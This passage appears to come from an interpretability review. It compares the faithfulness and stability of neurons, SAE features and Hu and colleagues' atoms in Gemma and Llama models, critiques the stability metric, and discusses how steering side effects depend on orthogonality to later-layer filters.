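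Hu and colleagues then used about 20,000 names of people, places and things to measure how close different units come to ideal atoms. They measured faithfulness, which is the share of variance that the units explain, and stability, which is the highest percentile at which the overlaps and the number of active units still meet the classical coherence condition for unique codes.

| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
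|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| SAE features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Hu and colleagues' atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The atoms came from SAEs with a threshold activation, trained across nearly all layers of two Gemma models and a Llama model. A language model, with manual checks, also rated the atoms as more likely than neurons or SAE features to have a single meaning.

The stability score does not show that the classical guarantee holds, because it can leave out the largest overlaps. The definition of near-orthogonality is also easier to meet than it looks. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees have a cosine of −0.5, but their inner product under the new definition is only −0.33, because S also shortens the vectors. High faithfulness required a dictionary that was large enough for the amount of data. This would also happen if the atoms partly memorised the names, so a test on ordinary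 text would be more convincing.

The choice of inner product matters less for control. The side effect of adding a direction d depends on ⟨w, d⟩, where w is a filter in a later layer. If A transforms the activations, d becomes Ad, w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and the product stays the same. Side effects therefore depend on whether a feature's atom is orthogonal to the filters that detect other features, rather than to those features' atoms.

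*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind, which pushes the encoder filter of one general feature towards a right angle with the decoder atom of another. The paper reports that the penalty greatly reduced the number of dead atoms. But these are the autoencoder's filters, and predicting an edit's side effects would require the filters that the language model itself uses.
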